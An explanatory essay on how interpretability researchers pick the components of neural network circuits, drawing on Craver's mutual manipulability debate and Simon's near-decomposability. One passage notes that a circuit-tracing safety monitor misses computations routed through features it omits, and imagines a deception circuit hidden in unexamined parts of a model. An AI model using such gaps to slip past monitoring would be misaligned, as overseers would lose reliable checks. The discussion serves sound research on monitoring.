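# How researchers decide what counts as a component of a neural network circuit

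## What a circuit is and what it takes to decide on its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, called weights or parameters, so engineers can read every weight and still not know how the network arrives at a particular answer. Researchers often explain a specific behaviour by proposing a circuit, which is a small part of the network's computation that they think produces that behaviour. To do so, they have to choose which pieces of the network to include, and there is more than one defensible rule for choosing them.

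### The transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it carries a list of numbers, a vector, through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. All of them read the stream, compute something from it and add the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, write the step from one layer to the next as

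$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. At any depth, then, the stream equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks have written so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for a fixed input amounts roughly to multiplying by a constant.)

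Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can draw on. It weights each position by how well its key matches the query, then adds the weighted mixture of information from these positions to the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the block's neurons.

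Because every head and block adds its output to a shared sum, a researcher can isolate what one of them contributed and change only that. But later heads and blocks respond nonlinearly to the whole sum, so the effect of removing two contributions together may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

Single neurons often make poor units of explanation, since one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is usually treated as a direction in activation space, the space of all values that a vector inside the model could take, and the direction can involve many neurons. The length of the vector along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers look for features with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining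 a few directions at a time from a large set. Barez and colleagues regard treating features as straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite computations that it describes badly.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A model's computational graph represents each computational step as a node and each flow of information between steps as an edge. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. In Barez and colleagues' definition, the nodes may be computational components, such as an attention module or an MLP block, or representational units, such as features. The edges represent information passing between nodes or transformations of that information. Other definitions are narrower. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, takes neurons as the nodes and weighted connections as the edges. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*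 (2026) treats a circuit as a yes-or-no label on every edge. The best circuit has the fewest edges labelled "yes" while preserving the model's behaviour when all other edges are knocked out. An exhaustive search for this circuit is computationally intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

The induction head gives a simple example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that can exploit repetition should predict C. Barez and colleagues describe how a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks does this, following a 2021 analysis by Elhage and colleagues. A previous-token head in the first layer writes information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C also carries information about B. At the final B, an induction head in the second layer computes a query that matches this information. The head therefore attends to the position of C and passes C on towards the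 output. The core of the circuit consists of these two heads, an edge from the first to the second, and an edge from the induction head to the output. The arrangement is more complicated in larger models, which have MLP blocks and more layers.

Most evidence for such a claim comes from intervention. Researchers ablate a unit by running the model as usual but replacing the unit's activation (the value or vector it outputs) with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. The unit's effect is $M$ on the normal run minus $M$ on the altered run, where $M$ is a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. A large drop means the model was relying on the unit.

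Activation patching copies a unit's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Suppose the second run uses A D C A B. The final B has no earlier B to match, which removes the basis for predicting C. If the previous-token head does what the circuit requires, then copying its output at the position of C from the original run into this one should restore the prediction. Path patching applies the same procedure to a single edge.

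Researchers can also ablate a whole circuit to test whether the behaviour depends on it, or ablate everything else to test whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They also report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, but they cite no study for this range.

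### Three questions in one

Researchers use the word "component" in different senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim of the field as identifying components whose activations are causally responsible for a behaviour, but then defines a model component as an entity that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. Every neuron in a network meets that definition, though far fewer would have activations that are causally responsible for a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues, in their chapter on evaluation, use "model components" for any unit of analysis, from a single feature to an entire circuit. It is clearer to use "candidate unit" for anything that a researcher could test for membership in a circuit, and "component" only for a candidate that meets a stated criterion. This separates three questions: which candidate units to start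 from, which of them belong to the circuit for a given behaviour, and where one part ends and the next begins.

Researchers disagree about which candidate components to start from. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists studies that start from neurons, attention heads, learned features and, for networks that run through time, trajectories in the space of internal states. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns against simply adopting the architecture's own divisions, because what a network represents does not reliably correspond to its neurons, heads or layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and compare features to subatomic particles, in that researchers have to posit both and then discover them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic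 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that one decomposition is correct for every purpose, and argue that someone who wants to control outputs may need different units from someone who wants to detect deception.

A complete list of a system's parts does not settle which of them belong to a particular mechanism. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* gives the example of a car that accelerates. The engine, the accelerator and the fuel tank are components of the mechanism that explains the acceleration. The mud-flaps and windscreen wipers are also parts of the car, but they are not components of that mechanism.

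Researchers can agree on what belongs to a circuit and still not know how to divide it into components. Both heads in the induction circuit matter to the prediction, but that alone does not settle whether they are two components or one component with two stages. It also does not settle whether the part of the induction head that chooses a position should count separately from the part that passes on the information there.

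The decisions do not always come in a fixed order, because a requirement about which parts belong in a circuit can help determine what the candidate parts are. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the observation that a network appears not to use all its parameters on every input, and trains a procedure to split the parameters into pieces. The training favours splits in which as few pieces as possible matter on any one input, and in which any selection that includes the pieces that matter is enough to compute the output.

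### Interpretability as a search for mechanisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) propose that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should study it as biologists study an organism, by looking for its functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of its functionally relevant components. They define a component as any unit or structure that serves a specific function within the system. They explicitly include circuits and representations spread over many neurons, as well as individual neurons and layers.

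The search uses three activities from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a behaviour down into sub-functions, localisation assigns a sub-function to the part of the system thought to carry it out, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. Rabiza builds on this account in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* and puts the selection of candidate parts first, but allows that decomposition begins with hypothetical parts and improves as researchers learn more.

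Kästner and Crook's main case is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, grouped the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections into the neurons that responded to curves. The resulting circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The team rejected the alternative explanation that these neurons detected particular curved objects rather than curves in general, because the neurons responded to synthetic curves whatever their fill or colour. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the proposed structure, and found that it responded much as the original did.

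Kästner and Crook count this last step as a severe test, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. Passing the test is good evidence about the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that matches only a model's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps, and the hand-built network was meant to match both. The test is weaker evidence about the boundaries between components, because someone who sorted the same neurons into different families would have written down the same weights and built a network that behaved identically.

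Kästner and Crook discuss the objection that neural networks may not decompose into parts with distinct roles at all. They reply that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how far a given network decomposes only by trying. This is a reasonable research policy, but it does not set a threshold for "functionally relevant", which a working criterion must do.

### Relevance and interaction strength

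Under a relevance criterion, a candidate unit belongs to the circuit if it makes a difference to the behaviour. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, the philosophers of science Craver, Glennan and Povich call an entity or activity constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it is part of the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon. Craver's test for this, mutual manipulability, requires that changing the part affects the behaviour and that changing the behaviour affects the part. Ablation and patching suit this kind of criterion, since both measure what happens to a behaviour when a unit changes. Of the three questions, relevance bears most directly on whether a unit belongs to the circuit.

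An interaction-strength criterion defines a component as a group of units that affect each other more than they affect the rest of the system, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon's work on nearly decomposable systems. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adapts the idea to neural networks, proposing that if circuits correspond to modules, researchers could find them by dividing the network's interaction graph so that there is as little interaction as possible between the parts, on a logarithmic measure. This criterion mainly helps researchers decide where one component ends and another begins.

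The car shows why neither can replace the other. The motor, linkage and blades of the windscreen wipers interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the drivetrain, so they form a good unit by interaction strength, but they do nothing for acceleration. The engine and the gearbox both matter to acceleration, but that does not determine whether to count them as one part or two.

Both criteria also presuppose a choice of candidate units, because a relevance test needs a unit to change and an interaction measure needs units to compare. Researchers can use interaction strength to revise that choice to some extent, by grouping small units into larger ones. But if two functions share a single neuron, no grouping of whole neurons will separate them.

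### What depends on the choice

Researchers soon use a circuit's list of components to decide what to act on. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that traces a circuit of features as a language model writes, and stops the output if features for explosives start to drive features for a chemical ingredient. The monitor covers only the units and connections its designers chose to include, so it won't stop the output if the same computation runs through features the circuit omits.

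Editing also depends on the choice of components. The editing method ROME patches activations from a normal run into a corrupted one, one MLP block at a time, to find the block that best restores the model's original answer. It then alters that block's output matrix. Because the candidates are whole MLP blocks, the edit is made to an MLP block, whatever role the attention heads may play. Barez and colleagues caution that finding and causally validating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. A backup pathway may take over after an edit disables the main one.

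The stakes are perhaps highest when someone claims to understand a model. Kästner and Crook give an example of how sound understanding helps. The image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this failure, but it became easy to explain once researchers discovered neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger of an incomplete search with an invented case in which a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that it has found no circuit for deception, while the circuit sits in the other 70 per cent. They recommend that researchers report how far the search went, for example by stating that no such circuit turned up among the nodes and edges with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. The meaning of that statement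 still depends on whether the nodes were attention heads or features.

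## Relevance criteria in the philosophy of science

When something touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, the worm backs away. Biologists know all of its neurons and how they connect to one another and to the muscles, but only some of these neurons belong to the mechanism for this behaviour. Craver and colleagues use the worm as their main example of how scientists could find out which ones do. The sensory neurons ALML and ALMR turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels through intermediate neurons to the VA and DA motor neurons, and from there to the muscles.

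Whether a part is relevant depends on the behaviour being explained. Craver and colleagues stress that mechanisms are for particular things the worm does, not for the worm as such, so a neuron may belong to one mechanism and not to another. They also distinguish a mechanism's components from its earlier causes. The worm's evolution and development help to explain why it reverses, but they are not components of the mechanism. Likewise, training is an earlier cause of what a neural network does and is not part of any circuit.

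### Mutual manipulability

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver based mutual manipulability on what neuroscientists do in the laboratory. They alter a part and watch the whole animal, and they give the animal a task and record from the part. Let $X$ be the candidate part and $\varphi$ its activity, such as a neuron's firing, and let $S$ be the whole system and $\psi$ its behaviour. Craver counts $X$'s activity as constitutively relevant to the behaviour if

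1. $X$ is a part of $S$;
2. in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to $\varphi$ changes $\psi$; and
3. in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to $\psi$ changes $\varphi$.

The test runs in both directions because either experiment can mislead on its own. *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (Weinberger, 2017) illustrates this with one of Craver's cases. A rat's hippocampus becomes active when the rat runs a maze, but this activity might be a side effect of running that doesn't help the rat find its way, which philosophers call a sterile effect. To rule that out, researchers have to disable or stimulate the hippocampus and see whether the rat's ability to run the maze changes. The other mistake is to include a background condition. Nobody can complete a word from its first few letters without a beating heart, but Craver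 does not count the heart as part of the mechanism for completing words.

Craver presented the three conditions as sufficient but not necessary for relevance. He separately counted a part as irrelevant if changing it does not change the behaviour and changing the behaviour does not change it. If only one of these changes affects the other, his conditions do not settle whether the part is relevant.

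| Changing the part changes the behaviour | Engaging the behaviour changes the part | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Component | The hippocampus in maze navigation |
| No | Yes | Undecided | Increased blood flow in the brain during a mental task |
| Yes | No | Undecided | The heartbeat, if starting the task leaves it unchanged |
| No | No | Not a component | A neuron that ignores the touch and that the worm can lose and still reverse |

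The undecided cases are awkward for Craver because they include the sterile effects and background conditions he wanted to exclude. In 2007 he excluded increased blood flow on the grounds that people could still perform the task without it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, conclude from passages like this that he was using mutual manipulability as a necessary condition too, despite what he wrote elsewhere. Craver and colleagues reject that reading and cite the places where he wrote "sufficient".

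If a component must pass the test in both directions, the test excludes sterile effects, but it also excludes any genuine part whose loss another part can make up for. If passing is sufficient but not necessary, the test excludes neither those parts nor sterile effects.

### The incoherence objection

The changes that Craver's conditions describe are ideal interventions, a notion he took from the philosopher James Woodward, who had developed it to analyse causation. On Woodward's account, $X$ is causally relevant to $Y$ if intervening on $X$ can change $Y$, provided the intervention affects $Y$ only through $X$. Otherwise, the change in $Y$ might come from some other effect of the intervention.

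In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that nobody can satisfy the proviso when $X$ is a whole and $Y$ is one of its parts. The worm's reversal consists of the activities of its neurons and muscles, so any change to the reversal is a change to at least one of those activities. An experimenter therefore cannot change the reversal first and then see whether the neurons respond.

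Baumgartner and Gebharter considered three ways to make sense of such an intervention. It might change the whole, which then changes the part; it might change the part, which then changes the whole; or it might change both directly. The first two require causation between a whole and its own part, which most mechanists reject because a cause and its effect must be separate events. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's point that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to speak its first half. The third violates Woodward's proviso, since the intervention does not change the part only by changing the whole.

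Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If parts and wholes satisfy Woodward's criteria, then constitution (the relation between a mechanism and the behaviour it makes up) is a form of causation. If constitution is not causal, then the interventions Craver asked for are impossible. Bert Leuridan accepts the first conclusion. Felipe Romero accepts the second and uses it to redefine components as the parts that inevitably change when someone intervenes on the whole. Krickel's solution is to relate a component causally to temporal parts of the behaviour instead of to the behaviour as a whole.

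Weinberger thinks the trouble arises because "intervening on the behaviour" can mean either starting the mechanism or changing something that happens later. For example, putting a rat into a maze starts the mechanism but does not guarantee that the rat will reach the end.

### Matched interlevel experiments

In 2021 Craver and colleagues removed this ambiguity by treating the behaviour as a process with a beginning and an end, following suggestions by the philosophers Harinen and Prychitko. They write $\psi_{in}$ for the conditions that start the process, such as the touch on the worm's head, and $\psi_{out}$ for its outcome, the backward movement. In a top-down experiment, the researcher intervenes on $\psi_{in}$. The touch is a separate event from the firing of ALML and comes before it, so the touch can cause the firing without any causation between whole and part.

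The revised test is called matched interlevel experiments. Craver and colleagues hold that the following results are jointly sufficient to establish that $X$'s activity $\varphi$ is relevant:

- CR1i: if an experimenter brings about $\psi_{in}$ while preventing or inhibiting $\varphi$, then $\psi_{out}$ changes or does not occur.
- CR1e: if an experimenter stimulates $\varphi$, then $\psi_{out}$ occurs.
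- CR2*: if an experimenter brings about $\psi_{in}$ and $\psi_{out}$ follows, then $\varphi$ occurs as well.
- Matching: the activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the observation experiment, and its values fall within an overlapping range.

For the worm, this means that touching the head while ALML is silent should produce no reversal, stimulating ALML with an electrode should produce a reversal without any touch, and ALML should fire when a touch leads to a reversal. The book chapter *Manipulationist New Mechanism* points out that these experiments are imagined, because Craver and colleagues cite no actual ones. It adds that scientists often rely on experiments at a single level. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, controlled the voltage across a nerve fibre, measured the resulting current, and inferred a flow of sodium ions that they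 had not measured. The revised test is only a sufficient condition, so it allows other ways of reaching the same conclusion, but it does not describe them.

The main addition is that the activity a stimulus produces in a neuron must match the activity that produces the later effect. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by stimulating the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. These are different activities, even though both could be called "activation". Activities can also differ in degree. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the neuron, but no amount of brushing will kill it. Both causal claims are true, but they hold over different ranges of firing, so they do not describe a single process. Craver and colleagues concede that they have no general account of what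 makes two activities the same in kind or of how much overlap is enough.

The condition applies to ablation, because setting a unit's activation to zero may give it a value that it never takes on ordinary text. A change in the output is then poor evidence about what the unit contributes in an ordinary run.

### Causal betweenness

For Craver and colleagues, the four conditions describe evidence that something is a component, meaning that it lies causally between $\psi_{in}$ and $\psi_{out}$. The input contributes to producing the component's activity, and that activity contributes to producing the output.

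Hans Reichenbach defined this relation by probabilities in 1956. Roughly, he held that $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$ if $C$ is more probable given $B$ than given $A$, and if $A$ makes no further difference to the probability of $C$ once $B$ has occurred. Wesley Salmon objected that an event can be on the path to an outcome even though it made that outcome less likely, as when a shot goes into the goal off the referee's head. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process, rather than a pattern of probabilities, that links the input to the component and the component to the output. They leave open exactly what makes a process productive.

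Because betweenness is separate from the experiments that test for it, a part can be a component and still fail the test. Craver and colleagues describe two such cases.

The first is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. If someone removes the bracket or changes its shape, pedalling no longer moves the bicycle, so the bracket passes the inhibition test. But nobody can drive the bicycle along a flat road by manipulating the bracket, as they could by turning the spindle. The bracket also works by staying unchanged while the rider pedals. The worm's neurotransmitters are similar, since their structure does not change with the signals they carry.

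The weights of a neural network raise the same difficulty. The output depends on them, but they stay fixed during a run whatever the input, so a researcher cannot record them responding to a prompt as a neuron's activation does. A researcher whose candidate units are sets of weights, as in the parameter decomposition described earlier, has to apply the observation test to the activity those weights produce.

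The second case is redundancy. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone. Normally both work, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the inhibition experiment shows no effect unless the system is under heavy strain. Both kidneys are still components. Under the 2007 conditions, neither would count as irrelevant, because their activity responds to the body's need for regulation. Both would be undecided cases, as would the bracket.

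### Objections to the revision

Baumgartner and Casini first object that the revision provides no way to show that a part does not belong. A part that fails one of the four conditions may still be a component that these experiments cannot detect. An explanation could therefore include any number of idle parts, and their failing the test would not count against it. Some philosophers already use the test to argue that devices outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Smart, for example, argued in 2022 that a wearable holographic display is a constituent of the process by which its user predicts the structure of proteins. Baumgartner and Casini note that a merely sufficient test could never count against such a claim. In circuit research, such a test could never show that an attention head is outside the circuit.

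A partial answer is to restate Craver's old condition for irrelevance in the new terms. A part would be irrelevant if the input does not affect it and inhibiting it does not affect the output. This condition would not wrongly exclude the two kidneys, which respond to the input, or the bracket, whose removal affects the output. It would exclude a backup that stays idle until the main part fails, though an idle backup is arguably not part of the process. It would not settle whether sterile effects are relevant, so it does not restore everything Craver wanted from the test.

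Another objection is that the revision abandons constitution altogether. The experimenter changes the input or the output, and Baumgartner and Casini point out that neither is the behaviour itself. If the behaviour is the relation between touch and reversal, changing it would mean changing how the worm responds to touch, for instance by rewiring its brain. The revision leaves only an ordinary search for the causes that lie between two events. Weinberger had already made the same criticism of Harinen's proposal. Someone could take any causal chain $X \to Y \to Z$, call the whole chain $C$, and truthfully say that $Y$ is a part of $C$, but the new label would explain nothing. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the revision solves the incoherence problem and argues that it does so by reducing constitution to causal mediation. Her examples are experiments on the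 action potential, the electrical pulse by which neurons signal.

This matters a lot if mechanistic explanation is supposed to be a distinct kind of explanation, but less for circuits, because researchers who patch activations are already looking for causal intermediaries. Weinberger himself allows that intermediaries are worth studying. Knowing what lies between $X$ and $Y$ helps people predict whether $X$ would still cause $Y$ if circumstances changed, even if nobody calls the intermediaries components.

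The most technical objection is about the meaning of "between". On one reading, a component only has to lie on a causal path from input to output. Baumgartner and Casini show that the test then requires more than is necessary. The observation experiment establishes that the input affects the part, and either of the other two experiments establishes that the part affects the output, so one of the three experiments is redundant and Matching is unnecessary.

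On a stricter reading, influence must be able to travel along the path. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and sufficiently low testosterone makes hair grow. If the drug cannot lower testosterone far enough, a path leads from the drug to hair growth but no influence can travel along it. Matching makes sense on this reading because it concerns the values at which each link works. But Baumgartner and Casini construct a system that meets all four conditions even though no influence ever passes through the candidate part. The input also switches on a second intermediate unit, and the system's behavior depends on which of three background contexts it is in.

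| Context | State of the candidate part | When the output is on | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On, whatever the input | When the candidate and the second unit are both on | Inhibition (CR1i) |
| 2 | Unaffected by the input; the experimenter switches it on | When the candidate is on | Stimulation (CR1e) |
| 3 | On when the input is on | When the second unit is on | Observation (CR2*) |

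The candidate affects the output only in the first two contexts, and the input affects the candidate only in the third. The candidate takes the same values throughout, so Matching holds as well.

The counterexample works only because each experiment takes place in a different context. Craver's 2007 conditions required both changes to occur "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", a phrase that the revised conditions omit. The counterexample disappears if all the experiments share one fixed background. For instance, consider a system whose variables are either on or off, in which the candidate and the output are both off when the input is off. If stimulating the candidate turns the output on while the input stays off, and turning the input on also turns the candidate on, then the input can produce the output through the candidate even if every other route stays in its off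 state.

Researchers can meet this requirement in a language model by holding the rest of the prompt constant, because the weights do not change between runs. They can also break it without noticing if they record activations on one set of prompts and ablate on another, or average the results over prompts that the model handles differently. The process they put together may then never take place on any single prompt.

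A further objection concerns the bicycle bracket. Baumgartner and Casini deny that the bracket lies causally between pedalling and movement, because pedalling has no effect on it. They compare it to the oxygen that a match needs to start a forest fire. The fire depends on the oxygen, but the match does not produce the oxygen. If Craver and colleagues count such conditions as components, then gravity and moderate temperatures also become components of cycling. Admitting only conditions that are parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but Craver and colleagues had dropped the requirement that a component be part of a larger object, and they regarded this as a side benefit of their revision.

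Baumgartner and Casini argue that restoring the requirement would bring back the original problem, but this seems too strong. The incoherence arose from intervening on a whole to change its parts. Using the whole only to limit the list of candidates requires no such intervention. The limit is also easy to draw for neural networks, since the computational graph defines what is inside the model.

### An alternative from the critics

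Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling. They accept the incoherence objection's premise that nobody can change a behaviour without changing some of its parts, and they use it to define components. A component belongs to a set of the behaviour's parts such that every cause of the behaviour also causes at least one member of the set. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any member would make this condition fail. The condition must also hold however many further causes researchers take into account.

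In principle, this definition gives a necessary and sufficient condition for being a component. Under it, both kidneys are components, though possibly in different minimal sets, and the bracket is not. In practice, researchers can support a verdict only by trying repeatedly to find a cause that changes the behaviour without changing the set. To show that a part is not a component, they have to search without success for any suitable set that contains it.

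The blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* tentatively raises a difficulty for No De-Coupling, which treats a behaviour and its component as two effects that a common cause reaches by separate paths. If the component is part of the behaviour, the two are not fully distinct, and it is unclear how they can be on separate causal paths. If this is right, the theory is open to a version of the objection that its authors raised against Craver.

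### Where the candidates come from

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, raises a doubt that bears more directly on how researchers divide a system into parts. Suppose the worm's reversal is a causal chain of neurons firing. Each firing also has an input and an output, so it is itself a chain of activities of channels in the neuron's membrane. If we keep replacing each link with its own chain, we eventually get one long sequence of elementary activities. Kistler argues that if being a component just means lying on this sequence, "neuron" is only a label for one stretch of it. Another scientist could group the links differently without disagreeing about any experimental result.

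He also objects that the account covers only simple chains, while many sensory neurons in the worm respond to touch in parallel. Craver and colleagues can answer this objection more easily, because they say explicitly that the process may branch, rejoin and contain redundant routes, and they offer the simple chain only as a simplification.

Kistler rejects the idea that parts are mere labels, because biologists manipulate and measure whole worms and single neurons. He proposes that each experiment should act on a variable with methods suited to its level, such as touching the head with an instrument of about the same size or recording from a neuron with an electrode inside it. Researchers would then build a causal model for each candidate and combine the models according to what lies inside what, in space and time. This gives neurons a place in the model alongside their channels, but the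 experimenter has to know what a neuron is before choosing the electrode.

Craver and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote, where they set aside the question of how to identify entities and tell them apart. The question comes up in real experiments. *Manipulationist New Mechanism* examines two studies of "flutter", the sensation of a rapid vibration on the skin, that David Kaplan had used to illustrate mutual manipulability. Talbot and colleagues vibrated the skin of monkeys and found neurons in the cortex, called quickly adapting cells, that fired in time with the vibration. Romo and colleagues then produced the sensation by stimulating the cortex directly, and the monkeys compared frequencies by pressing buttons. Their electrodes drove clusters of neurons rather than individual cells, and the researchers hoped the clusters were mostly quickly adapting cells. The Matching condition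 includes no rule for deciding whether the type of cell observed in the first study and the patch of tissue stimulated in the second count as the same unit.

A unit can pass even a perfectly matched set of experiments when part of it is irrelevant. If ALML meets all four conditions, so does a unit consisting of ALML and an unrelated neuron that stays silent throughout. Inhibiting the pair stops the reversal, reproducing its normal activity (ALML firing and the other neuron silent) causes a reversal, and touching the head produces the same pattern of activity.

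The minimality requirement in No De-Coupling would remove the silent neuron only if the researcher had listed it as a separate variable. Likewise, an attention head that does two unrelated jobs qualifies as a component because of one of them, and the circuit then includes the other job too.

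## Interaction-strength criteria and near-decomposability

The silent neuron that passes the relevance tests together with ALML would fail a test of interaction strength, because the two neurons have no effect on each other. Herbert Simon, whose work inspired such tests, asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why scientists can so often treat something very complicated, such as a cell or a star, as a simple part of something larger.

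Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts within the same subsystem interact strongly, while different subsystems interact only weakly. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only in aggregate, for example through their averages.

### Heat in a building

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building. Once each room has evened out, one temperature per room is enough to describe what happens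 next.

Simon describes the building by a matrix whose coefficient $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is large if the two cubicles share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is at most some small value $\varepsilon$. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable.

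A smaller building makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose it has four cubicles in a row, two in each of two rooms. The coefficient is 1 per hour between cubicles 1 and 2, 0.01 through the wall between cubicles 2 and 3, and 1 between cubicles 3 and 4. The temperatures then follow

$$\dot T_1 = T_2 - T_1, \qquad \dot T_2 = (T_1 - T_2) + 0.01\,(T_3 - T_2),$$
$$\dot T_3 = 0.01\,(T_2 - T_3) + (T_4 - T_3), \qquad \dot T_4 = T_3 - T_4.$$

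Any set of starting temperatures is a sum of four patterns, each of which fades at its own constant rate. The rates are 0, about 0.00995, 2 and about 2.01. The zero belongs to the average temperature of the building, which never changes. The rate of 0.00995 belongs to the difference between the two rooms, and the two fast rates belong to differences inside the rooms. Each room therefore evens out about 200 times faster than the building does. Half of a difference inside a room disappears in about 21 minutes, while half of the difference between the rooms takes almost three days. (These figures are a calculation for the smaller building. Simon's own diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms.)

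Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. After two hours they are at about 25.0, 24.7, 5.3 and 5.0 degrees, and after a week at about 16.9, 16.9, 13.1 and 13.1. If the first two cubicles had started at 20 and 30 degrees instead, every reading after a week would differ by less than a hundredth of a degree. The second room responds to the first room's average temperature and almost not at all to how the heat was distributed there, which is what Simon means by "in an aggregate way".

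Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, had already given the idea its mathematical form. They represented a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. For the small building, the aggregate system consists of two average temperatures. It predicts that the difference between the rooms fades at a rate of 0.01, which is within about half a per cent of the true rate. The prediction gets worse as the wall gets thinner:

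| Coefficient through the wall | Rate predicted from the room averages | True rate | Error | How many times faster a room evens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% | 201 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 5% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 31% | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.586 | 71% | 3 |

In the last row, the wall is no different from a partition, so there is no longer a reason to group the cubicles in pairs. But the table gives no cutoff for when the rooms stop being units. Simon accepted this and wrote that the number of systems that qualify as nearly decomposable depends on how close an approximation we require.

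A group needs more than weak links to the outside to be treated as one component. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between groups and to properties of the groups themselves, including how hard each one is to split further. If a second thick wall ran through the middle of a room, the room's temperature would take days to even out, and its average would be a poor guide to the temperature of either half.

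### Choosing an interaction and a cut-off

The same system can have units at several levels. Simon illustrates this with chemical bonds. Covalent bonds, which hold molecules together, have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds, which can link one molecule to another, have about 10. If a chemist sets the cut-off $\varepsilon$ just below the strength of a covalent bond, the units are molecules. If the cut-off is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules joined by hydrogen bonds merge into larger units. Both divisions are correct, so a researcher who uses interaction strength to find the components of a circuit has to state the cut-off.

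The researcher also has to specify which interaction to measure. Simon proposed identifying social groups by who interacts with whom rather than who lives near whom. He pointed out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. Adams and Maher's *Cognitive Spread* gives the example of a philosophy department with offices scattered across a campus. The offices form one department because their occupants constantly meet and email each other, while the dean's office receives only a short report of their decisions. By the same reasoning, two attention heads could belong to one component even if many layers lie between them.

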